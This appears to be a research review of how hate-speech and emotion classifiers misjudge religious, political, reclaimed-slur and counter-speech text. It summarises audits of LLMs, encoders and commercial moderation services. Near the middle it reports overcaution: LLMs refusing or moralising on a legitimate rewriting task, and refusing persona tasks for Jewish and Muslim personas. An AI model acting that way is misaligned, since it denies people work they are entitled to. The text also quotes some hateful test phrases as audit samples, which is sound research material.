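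More context could introduce errors. With a harmless entry under the title about a Syrian "invasion", the classifier also receives somebody else's hostile word. A full thread contains many more words by other people, and the QAnon errors show that an LLM can attribute such words to the wrong person. Anyone who adds threads to a monitoring system should therefore test it on the same posts with and without them, and count both false alarms and missed hate.

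People sometimes misread irony even when they can see the conversation around it. To find ironic tweets for *A Corpus of Misunderstood Irony on Turkish Social Media* (2026), Çöltekin and Güneş searched for reports that somebody had misunderstood irony. The reports alone were not reliable enough, so they had three annotators label the candidates along with other tweets, 3,000 in all. The people who had misread the irony could usually have scrolled up to see what it was about. Software that monitors a school account may not have that context, because a joke between two pupils can depend on something that happened at lunch.

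## Tests on religious and political text

Religious and political writers often use threatening language by convention. A psalmist may ask God to break the teeth of the wicked, and a prophet may announce that a city will burn. Mourners lament that God has abandoned them, and preachers tell their congregations to fear judgment. Candidates of every party promise to fight for their voters and crush the other side. People who know these genres rarely take such words as a sign of danger, but a classifier trained on ordinary tweets may flag "wrath" or "fight" as one.

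The names of emotions can mean something different in a religious setting. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) describes the Arabic term *khawf*, which is related to fear but includes awe before God. A man who writes that he trembles with *khawf* during prayer may be describing something he values. A "fear" label would be partly right, but an analyst who took it as a sign of distress would misunderstand him. Moral instruction is also hard to classify, because a sentence about how to dress or whom to marry may contain no emotional words, and people from different communities may disagree about whether it is advice or an attack.

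Very little research tests emotion classifiers on sermons, scripture or prayer. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues remark that language-processing researchers have hardly studied religion, except in work on moderating antisemitism and Islamophobia. Vora, Blau and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model for Bible sentiment analysis*, used a model to compare the sentiments in the verses of the Sermon on the Mount. *Women in ISIS Propaganda* (2019) used a list of emotion words to compare the Islamic State's material with that of a mainstream religious group. The list came from readers' reactions to news stories, which may be a poor guide to how believers react to a religious text. Neither study measured how often its software misread the text. Nobody therefore knows how often today's systems label a harmless prayer as angry, and the best available evidence comes from tests of related tasks.

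### Religious advice in three Arabic dialects

The most informative recent test concerns sexism, which many hate-speech policies cover. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset called MuDAS from 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The comments came from videos about subjects such as marriage, work and women's clothing, so sexist and harmless remarks appeared in the same discussions. Three native speakers of each dialect judged every comment in it. They counted a comment as sexist if it demeaned women, discriminated against them, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harming them.

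Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic encoders, AraBERT and MARBERT, on part of the collection. They tested both on 1,347 other comments, alongside GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism, either alone or with 24 labelled examples. Measured against the annotators' majority judgement, it did slightly better than AraBERT, with an average F1 over the two labels of 0.80 when given examples, compared with AraBERT's 0.77.

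Although the scores are similar, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged more harmless comments, and the encoders missed more sexist ones. Among comments that all three annotators considered harmless, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 18% to 23%, depending on the prompt, and the encoders flagged 12% to 14%. Among comments that all three considered sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra found 93% and the encoders 78% to 80%. The published counts also imply that GPT-5.6 Terra's overall false positive rate was about 27% when it was given examples. It missed an average of 64 sexist comments at a recall of 88.8%, so about 571 of the 1,347 comments were sexist and 776 were not. It wrongly flagged 206 of those 776.

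A single coder then sorted errors by type. One group contained 89 harmless comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged with both prompts but both encoders correctly let through. Another contained 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra found with both prompts but both encoders missed. The table gives the main types in each group.

| Type of comment | Wrongly flagged only by GPT-5.6 Terra | Missed only by the encoders |
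|---|---|---|
| Religious or modesty advice | 35 | – |
| Neutral debate about roles, money or law | 22 | – |
| Attack on one particular woman | 12 | – |
| Sexist generalisation within a longer comment | – | 21 |
| Prescriptive or "benevolent" view of gender roles | – | 20 |
| Victim-blaming | – | 9 |
| Sarcasm, metaphor or insult to one woman | – | 9 |
| Policing of women's modesty | – | 8 |

One of the 35 comments reads, in translation, "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice". All three Egyptian annotators considered it harmless, as they did 23 of the 35 comments in total. In each of the other 12 cases, one annotator had called the comment sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra's label matched that annotator's.

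Bazaid and Zubiaga caution that their data can't establish that the model is biased against religion. It may misclassify comments because they are religious, or because its classifications reflect different gender norms from the annotators'. Its 22 errors on neutral debate about roles, money and law fit the second explanation, since those comments fell outside the religious category. Bazaid and Zubiaga also sorted only the errors, not the comments the models classified correctly, so readers can't calculate an error rate for religious advice or compare it with the rate for secular advice.

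Telling women they have no choice about the hijab is arguably sexist under the definition in the prompt, even if the annotators disagreed. But the annotators did label comments that policed women's modesty as sexist, and they had guidelines with examples of borderline cases, while the model received only the definition. Still, they were only nine people aged 20 to 31, two men and one woman for each dialect, and they can't speak for everyone in three countries. A platform could reasonably adopt a stricter rule than theirs. It should then publish the rule, and a monitoring agency should not treat the resulting flags as evidence that devout commenters hate women.

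The encoders' better record on religious advice is also less impressive than it looks, because they had been trained on thousands of labels by the same nine people whose judgements Bazaid and Zubiaga used as the standard. They also missed all eight comments in the table that policed women's modesty, which suggests they may have flagged too few comments on the whole subject as sexist. Another comment they missed, which all three annotators had called sexist, claimed that "most psychiatric medication is taken by spinsters and divorced women".

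These rates apply to a sample that deliberately included many likely cases of sexism. An early screening model had flagged 42% of the sampled comments, compared with 17% of everything collected. Harmless material would be more common among ordinary comments, and probably easier to recognise.

### Training on disagreement

When annotators disagree about moral and religious comments, one possible remedy is to train an encoder classifier on the disagreement. The classifier normally learns only the label most annotators chose, called a hard label. With soft labels, it learns the share of annotators who called a comment sexist, so a comment that one of three annotators called sexist gets a target of 0.33.

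Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how far a model's estimate was from the annotators' actual votes. With *s* for the true share of "sexist" votes and *ŝ* for the model's estimate, the distance is:

Distance = 2 × |*s* − *ŝ*|

Soft labels hardly changed how well the encoders matched the annotators' majority label. In seven of eight combinations of encoder and test set, they brought the estimates closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments, but in six of the eight they moved the estimates further away on unanimous ones.

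Both can happen if soft labels make a model less certain about every comment without helping it identify which ones people dispute. Suppose its estimated probability of sexism rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for two harmless-looking comments. If one of three annotators had called the first comment sexist, its distance falls from 0.47 to 0.07. If no annotator had called the second one sexist, its distance rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

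None of the models reliably picked out the comments on which annotators disagreed, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them to send disputed religious comments to human reviewers. The best model had a 67% chance of ranking a disputed comment above an undisputed one, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple word-based model. Soft labels also can't help with comments like the one about the hijab, because all three annotators cleared it and its target is zero with either kind of label.

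GPT-5.6 Terra did benefit from a similar change to its prompt. When the researchers asked how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, the model's average F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.81, and its average distance from the annotators' votes fell from 0.47 to 0.40. The prompt is easy to try, but it improved the model's decisions only slightly.

### A politician's name in a neutral sentence

A classifier may react more to who is mentioned in a political text than to what the writer feels. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, using an encoder their own laboratory had built. The encoder predicts emotions in Polish political posts, including valence (how negative or positive a text is), which they report on a scale from 0 to 100.

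Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 texts to train and test the encoder, with five students rating each text. The encoder performed well by the usual standard, as its valence scores on texts outside the training set had a 0.87 correlation with the students' ratings.

The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, with no other text. A name by itself expresses no emotion, so a neutral model should give every name about the same score, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. They also put the names into identical neutral sentences and identical political ones, which is closer to how people use such software.

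To test whether the differences followed party lines, Plisiecki and colleagues used regression to estimate how much of the variation party affiliation and gender together explained. They then removed the 459 training texts that mentioned the politicians (less than 6% of the total) and trained a second encoder on the rest.

| Text given to the encoder | Variation explained, original encoder | Variation explained, after removing the texts |
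|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 66.5% | 42.1% |
| Name in a neutral sentence | 52.0% | 22.4% |
| Name in a political sentence | 66.2% | 10.4% |

The original encoder gave politicians from the governing right-wing coalition, United Right, the lowest average scores. Given only names, it scored the main opposition group, Civic Coalition, 5.8 points higher. After the removal, that gap shrank to 1.6 points.

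The percentages in the table are less precise than they look, because the regressions covered only 22 politicians and used five explanatory variables. With that design, random scores would produce an explained share of about 24% on average. All three original figures are well above that and were statistically significant, though the one for neutral sentences only barely. After the removal, the figures for both kinds of sentence were no higher than chance would produce. The estimated effect of gender is unreliable because only two of the 22 politicians were women. When gender was left out, party explained 49% of the variation for names alone, just short of significance.

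The removal is good evidence that the bias came mostly from those 459 texts, but weaker evidence about why. Plisiecki and colleagues think the students gave harsher ratings to texts that mentioned politicians they disliked, even though they were told to rate the emotion in the text. The posts about the government may also have been more negative to begin with. Removing the posts also removes the students' ratings of them, so it can't separate the two explanations.

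The researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by checking the average valence of the texts that mentioned each politician, which explained only 17.5% of the variation in the name scores. But that average comes from the students' own ratings, so it should have reflected any bias in them. The weak relationship is therefore hard to count as evidence that the ratings were biased.

A short questionnaire about the students' politics didn't show whether their views had driven the scores. Fifteen of the 20 replied, and all supported the freedom of gay and lesbian people to live as they wish. If progressive views had driven the scores, the encoder should have favoured the New Left over Confederation, a right-wing to far-right opposition party, but its scores for names were about three points higher for Confederation. The researchers suggest that the students may have disliked the government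 more than they disliked the right.

A name could shift the score of a single text by up to about six points, which would seldom change a decision about one post but could distort comparisons between groups. If supporters of the governing party mention their own leaders more often than other people do, the software will rate their posts as more negative even when they otherwise write the same things. An analyst could then wrongly report that government supporters were angrier, even with a large sample and a small margin of error.

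Plisiecki and colleagues advise against relying on removing names, because bias can enter in other ways. Some training texts, for instance, mentioned the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of the governing party's leader. The researchers suggest word lists as a more neutral but less accurate alternative. A list without politicians' names would avoid this particular bias, and anyone could inspect it. Word lists would be a poor solution for religious text, however, since the widely used NRC list links "mosque" to anger.

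### Political bias in later models

A politician's affiliation can also affect how LLMs classify sentiment, though the direction differs from the Polish result. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) examined how models judge a text's sentiment towards a named politician. The models rated sentiment as more negative for right-wing and far-right politicians and more positive for those on the left and in the centre. These differences were more pronounced in the larger Llama and Qwen models than in the smaller ones. In Arabic, the smaller Llama model had no significant bias against far-right politicians, but the larger one did. Choosing a larger model may therefore increase political bias even if it reduces some other errors.

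The Polish encoder, by contrast, gave a far-right party some of its highest scores. An agency can't correct for political bias with one standard adjustment, because different systems may favour different parties.

The prompt can introduce bias as well. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave LLMs political personas and asked them to classify sentiment towards 30 topics. A strong political role could shift a model's labels towards the views associated with that role, so that they matched the reference labels less often. Thirty topics are too few to rank ideologies, and the paper warns against doing so. Even so, assigning the model a political side in a monitoring prompt risks biasing its labels.

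*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that leading LLMs tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-conservative parties. It tested whether models could predict votes in parliament, so it did not measure how often they mislabel posts.

None of these four studies measured how often software wrongly labels an ordinary supporter's campaign post as hate or a threat. The Turkish sarcasm test comes closer, because many of the harmless entries that LLMs flagged were political jokes and criticism.

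### What models associate with a faith

Some LLMs have associated particular emotions with particular religions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues took 7,586 short accounts of real events, such as a grandmother's death or a betrayal by friends. They told seven LLMs to adopt the persona of a Jew, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or non-religious person, and to name the main emotion that person would feel. The religious personas were devout, practising or only culturally religious.

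All the models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, whatever the event. Llama 2 models often attributed shame to Jews. The smaller Llama 3 model frequently assigned Jewish personas the emotion *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining. Llama 2 models often assigned Hindus *ahimsa*, the principle of nonviolence, while Llama 3 models often assigned them *krodha*, or wrath. These opposite stereotypes suggest that the models were repeating words they associated with a religion, with little understanding of its teachings.

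Some models also refused to answer for certain faiths. One version of Llama 2 refused 56% of the time for Jewish personas and 32% for Muslim ones, compared with 6% for Catholics and almost never for non-religious people. Newer models refused less often, but the smaller Llama 3 model still refused 7.7% of the time for Jewish personas and 7.4% for Muslim ones. The larger Llama 3 model refused less than 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o never refused and showed only small differences between religions, apart from Buddhism.

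This test measured stereotypes by having the model guess an emotion from a person's religion and a short description of an event, so it doesn't show that a model would misread a post written by a Hindu. The result is still a reason for monitors not to add an author's religion to the prompt in the hope of improving the labels, at least until they have tested the effect.

Refusals by large language models (LLMs) could also distort monitoring. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine LLMs to rewrite abusive English posts politely while keeping their meaning. Although the request was legitimate, the models refused it or added moral commentary in 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Religion's share of the refused posts was 1.49 times its share of all the posts. The ratio was 1.36 for political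 ideologies and 1.63 for nationality, the highest of any topic.

The posts in this test were abusive, so the results don't directly show how models handle prayers or campaign speeches. Refused posts also tended to have higher toxicity scores, and the ratios don't separate the effect of topic from that of harsher language. When Chou and colleagues tested LLMs as moderators, they counted posts blocked by a provider's filter as flagged. A monitoring system with the same rule could still flag some posts about religion or politics because the model refused to judge them.

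A single word may be enough to trigger a wrong label. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a harmless meme with the word "Jewish" in its caption. Two models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled it hateful, and their explanations described derogatory language that wasn't there. This is one example from small, old models, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

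### What counts as religious language

Before researchers can measure errors on religious text, they have to decide which texts are religious. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse*, Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this on more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations, four secular and five religious. They searched for religious terms from a list drawn from handbooks on religion and ecology, and separately asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B whether each sentence contained religious language.

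The word list identified 2.4% of the sentences as religious, GPT-4o mini 1.2% and Llama 1.4%. The list flagged a sentence about a "dirty deal" that "sacrifices communities of color", which both LLMs labelled secular. It missed a verse of Psalm 121 in which the speaker looks to the hills and wonders who will help, because the verse contains none of the list's terms. Both LLMs labelled the verse religious. They disagreed on seven occurrences of the complaint "Goddamn weather channel, never right". Only Llama labelled it religious in four cases, and only GPT-4o mini did in the other three.

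All three methods agreed on 97.6% of sentences from secular organisations and 89.6% of those from religious ones. The higher agreement on secular sites comes mainly from sentences that obviously have nothing to do with religion, so it doesn't show that religious organisations' writing is harder to classify. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o mini agreed with more than half of the word list's "religious" labels on religious organisations' sites, but only about one in seven on secular ones. The methods therefore disagree most about religious vocabulary in secular writing.

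The researchers had told the LLMs to ignore purely descriptive references, such as the names of sacred books, so some disagreement was inevitable. The disagreement would still affect any test of religious text, because a sample chosen with a word list would include many secular uses of "sacrifice" and leave out some scripture. A platform that tried to treat religious language more leniently would have the same problem.

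### Scripture as a political weapon

Treating religious language more leniently would also protect people who use it to attack others. In *God says we are right!*, Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2026) examined about 124 million tweets from 32,500 accounts that Twitter had suspended and linked to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Turkey and Iran. Using software, they found about 59,000 tweets with passages from the Quran and 260,000 that cited hadith, the recorded words and actions of the Prophet Muhammad.

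The researchers then read 3,973 of these tweets that also contained political names or places. Many were not political, partly because words such as "Egypt" appear in the religious texts. Others used scripture to praise a government or attack its opponents. They often quoted a passage condemning a group from the past and applied it to a present-day enemy. Saudi accounts condemned Qatar with a verse about God destroying a society whose elite is disobedient, and an Iranian account used the same verse to condemn Saudi Arabia.

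Some of the tweets went further than political criticism. Two from the Emirati accounts contained a supposed hadith that Persian is the language God hates most. In another tweet, a user accused a Christian journalist of attacking Islam and complained that nobody in Qatar would stop the journalist. The user quoted a verse that lists death and crucifixion among the penalties for waging war against God. A rule that exempted scripture from moderation would leave that tweet up, although the journalist could reasonably take it as a threat.

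This evidence shows that an exemption would be easy to abuse, but not how much hate one would protect. Fawzi and colleagues studied propaganda and didn't count hateful posts, and the clearly hateful tweets are only a handful of examples. The accounts are also unusual, because Twitter had already identified them as part of state-linked operations. Ordinary believers may almost never quote the Quran to attack anyone.

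Treating religious wording as suspicious would be as unreliable as exempting it. Twitter reported that many of the Saudi accounts had posted large amounts of non-political material to disguise their activity, so even a propagandist's religious quotation could be harmless filler. An Egyptian account quoted a verse about martyrs to honour the dead and support the army and police. Flagging that verse would also flag posts by families in mourning. The same problem arises when platforms remove Arabic posts containing "shaheed", often translated as "martyr".

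In many of the political tweets, the attack was in what the user had added to the verse, such as a hashtag about Qatar or a sentence about the journalist. A classifier that processes the whole post has a fair chance of detecting the attack. It has much less chance if someone replies to the journalist with the verse alone, because a worshipper could post the same words without addressing anyone.

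## Audits of moderation systems: identity words, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial moderation system, but they can often send it text and record what it flags. This lets auditors run controlled tests, in which they send two texts that differ in only one feature, such as the group mentioned, and compare the results. If a system always flags "My new neighbours are Muslim" but never "My new neighbours are Methodist", the name of the religion must have made the difference.

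### HateCheck and its pairs

The best-known set of such tests is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Its 3,728 short English texts cover 29 kinds of test, including threats, swearing and misspelled insults. They also cover reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use with pride or affection, and counter-speech, which quotes or describes hate to oppose it. Most of the texts come from templates with a gap for the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

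HateCheck counts both "I have so much disdain for these women" and "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested the pair on Hy4 Preview, a Chinese LLM, in September 2026. The model labelled only the second sentence hateful and described the first as strong personal dislike.

In other HateCheck pairs, the two texts should get opposite verdicts. An invented example is "Immigrants are vermin" and "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed". A system that flags any text containing "vermin" would treat every group alike but wrongly flag the second text. An audit therefore needs both kinds of pair.

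### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services that websites use to screen comments (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Their first experiment used texts from four labelled datasets, and about half of the texts were hateful. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open hostility, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implied hate, such as stereotypes without slurs. An early LLM wrote the ToxiGen texts.

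The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service flagged, then the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
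| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen may be a mistake, because the study's accuracy figure for the same test implies a miss rate of about 54%.

A service's error rate depends on the texts it is tested on. Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts in one collection and 42% in another. It did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also published that collection, so the texts may have been unusually close to Perspective's training data. A customer who saw only that result would badly overestimate how much implied hate the service finds.

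Some of these errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would have helped much.

Results also varied by the group a text was about. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged statements were harmless. Four of the five services were worse at separating hateful from harmless ToxiGen statements when the statements were about LGBTQ people than when they were about women. Microsoft's AUC, adjusted for comparing groups, was 0.71 for women and 0.49 for LGBTQ people. OpenAI was the exception, with 0.82 for women and 0.86 for LGBTQ people.

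These differences could arise because the statements about some groups were harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues took 34 terms for minority groups and replaced each with a counterpart, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Most minority terms raised the score, though often only slightly. The effect was most consistent for LGBTQ terms, and "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above 0.5. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score, which may let hate against them go undetected. OpenAI's service had the smallest bias overall.

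Swapping words doesn't always produce a fair comparison. One test pair contains the claim that "jews run the government" and the same claim about Christians. Only the first repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a good system should score it higher. The researchers therefore relied partly on very simple sentences like the ones about fun. They also found that Google's service, despite its many false positives, showed no large bias against Muslims in the swaps, and they couldn't fully explain why. A high error rate on texts about a group therefore doesn't prove that the group's name caused the errors.

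Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen and sorted them by type. They estimated how much each word contributed to the score by hiding words and rescoring the text. The table gives the share of each service's false positives in four of the categories.

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
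| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of each service's mistakes. They don't show how often a service flagged counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, because they also depend on how many of each the collections contained. Google's 0% for reclaimed slurs, for instance, could mean that it made far more mistakes of other kinds.

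The labels were imperfect as well. The two researchers thought that 2% to 13% of the "harmless" texts were hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. The published false positive rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. The services may also have changed since 2024.

### Twitch's chat filter

Chat on the live-streaming site Twitch moves too fast for many streamers to moderate by hand. Twitch offers them AutoMod, which holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod in private channels they created so that nobody outside the team would see the hateful messages.

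They used three automated accounts. The first posted messages in the chat, the second recorded which ones a viewer would see, and the third received AutoMod's reports of which messages it had held and why. Some messages, many with slurs, reached neither of the other two accounts, so the researchers concluded that a separate Twitch filter had removed them before AutoMod processed them. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the team had to create about 30. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent around 300,000 messages, most with AutoMod's four discrimination filters on the strictest setting.

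AutoMod and the earlier filter together stopped 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. On two collections of implied hate, they stopped only 6% to 7% of the hateful messages. On DynaHate, a collection of texts people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, they stopped 41% of both the hateful and the harmless messages, so a blocked message was no more likely to be hateful than one that got through.

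Swearing seems to explain much of this. An LLM that checked the errors found no swear words in 89.8% of the missed hate, but found some in 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that the filters blocked. Shukla and colleagues also took 110 offensive posts that contained no slurs and had passed the filters, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for it. The filters then blocked all 110. This was correct, since Twitch bans hateful slurs, but the filters should also have blocked the originals, which included jokes about Black people being criminals and Muslims being bombers.

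Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when a user clearly means them in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences around them. One sentence was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences on a middle setting and 98.5% on the strictest one.

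Those two figures cover only sentences built around phrases that the researchers had picked as sensitive. There were just 20 phrases, and a filter that blocks a phrase can fail on every sentence containing it. Across the audit's four main collections, AutoMod blocked 16% of all harmless messages. The test does show that AutoMod can't apply Twitch's own exception. A streamer who runs a chat for gay teenagers could add the blocked words to a list of permitted ones, but that would also let people use them as insults.

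Better software could probably find more hate than AutoMod does. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's published rules to several LLMs, none with more than 70 billion parameters, and these found a larger share of it. The comparison leaves out speed, which matters in a live chat.

The earlier filter may be worse than AutoMod for someone wrongly flagged, because a moderator can release a message that AutoMod has held, but a message removed by the earlier filter never enters the queue. Two variants of the n-word were among the most frequent words in the messages it removed. The filter may be a reasonable defence against racist abuse, but it would presumably also remove friendly uses of the word between Black users.

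### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested how well moderation systems distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse. They used 300 posts, with 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur beginning with "f", and "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The majority judged the use to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

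The audit covered Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, four general LLMs related to these systems, and Perspective. With a basic prompt, none of them was more accurate than a program that labels every post as reclaimed, which would have been right 59% of the time. WildGuard was the least accurate, at 37%, because it flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

All the systems did best on "bitch" by most measures and worst on the n-word. Across the three slurs, their agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, only Llama 3 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. Chance and Chang point out that the reclaimed use of "bitch" extends well beyond the group the word targets, while the reclaimed n-word belongs to Black communities. That might explain the difference if training data contain more friendly uses of "bitch", but the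 audit can't establish the cause.

The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't mention this, which made the test harder for the software. A post that is affectionate from a Black user may be racist from a white one, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects missing information more than poor reading. The results still count against using the software for monitoring, where it usually lacks the same information, and a better model might not improve them.

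The audit has other limits. Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate and were written to be hard to classify. WildGuard is mainly a filter for chatbot requests, and the researchers had to treat its "harmful" label as meaning "derogatory". The general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody has published the same test on the leading models of late 2026.

### What definitions change

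A system may misjudge reclaimed slurs because its rules don't mention them, so Chance and Chang tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as disparagement. The prompt also told the systems to assume that the author belonged to the community. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard couldn't take added instructions. Of the six systems that could, four improved, by 0.11 to 0.27 in F1, and two got worse.

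Without definitions in the prompt, the models' explanations mentioned features of the particular post, such as emojis, affection or playfulness. With them, the explanations repeated the definitions' vocabulary, whichever label the models chose. "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how the models justified their labels more than how they chose them.

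That conclusion is a little too strong, because vocabulary and accuracy can't be measured on the same scale, and an F1 gain of 0.27 is large. One of the four improved systems, Omni-Moderation, is also hard to interpret, because the study analyses written explanations from it, and the service ordinarily returns only scores.

The evidence from ShieldGemma is more convincing. When the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, it fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. So the statement mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient, rather than better at telling the two uses apart, and this raised its score because most of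 the posts were reclaimed. In a forum where most uses of the n-word are racist, the same change would mainly let through more abuse.

### Errors that affect every group

The most recent of these audits, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four Chinese LLMs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, was 95% to 97%. Newer models do very well on tests of this kind, but they may have seen HateCheck in training because it has been public since 2021.

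One model, MiniMax, still wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counter-speech texts (16%), which quoted hate in order to challenge it. One of its explanations was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". MiniMax had identified the quotation and flagged the text anyway, so more context might not have helped. Its developers would have to change how it treats quoted hate. These mistakes might not reach human reviewers if the model selects the cases for review, because MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of all its errors.

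The errors on counter-speech were spread evenly across the groups in the quotations, so a test that only swaps one group for another would miss these errors. In practice, they would mostly affect people who answer hate, many of whom belong to the groups under attack.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the rule should cover. All four models gave the wrong answer on 26 texts, and 24 of those, such as "You are human garbage", abused an individual or another target outside HateCheck's protected groups. HateCheck therefore labels such texts non-hateful, but many platforms would remove them under a rule against harassment.

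### Raw gaps and controlled gaps

Auditors disagree about how to measure unfairness between groups. The simplest method is to compare a system's error rates on all the texts about each group, but a gap can reflect differences in the texts as well as bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The 10.4% comes from only 13 errors, eight of them on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

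*Same Sentence, Different Construct* therefore repeats the comparison with the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each template, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0:

Excess error = error on the version about one group − average error on the other six versions

If a model misses the version about women and catches the other six, the excess for women is 1. If it misses all seven, the excess is 0, because the sentence was hard whichever group it named. The controlled gap is the average excess over the templates.

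GLM's controlled gap in false positives for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of at least 6.8. With 96 templates, that is a difference of three or four sentences, and the error range is 0.2 to 7.8 points. Some bias against the group's name may remain, but the evidence is weak. Most of the other gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero.

Hy4's rate of missed hate was 8.3 points higher for women than for the other groups, with otherwise identical wording. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax had no clear gap. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others. In 22 of these, its explanation treated the attack on women as personal or denied that it targeted the group, while its explanation for at least one other version mentioned a protected group. For example, Hy4 read "I really can't stand women like you"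 as dislike of one person, but read the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. Such explanations would mislead a moderator, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its verdict.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not significantly reduce the gap for women, which was still 6.7 points for Hy4, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't mention immigrants. Anyone who writes a policy into a prompt should check which groups it leaves out.

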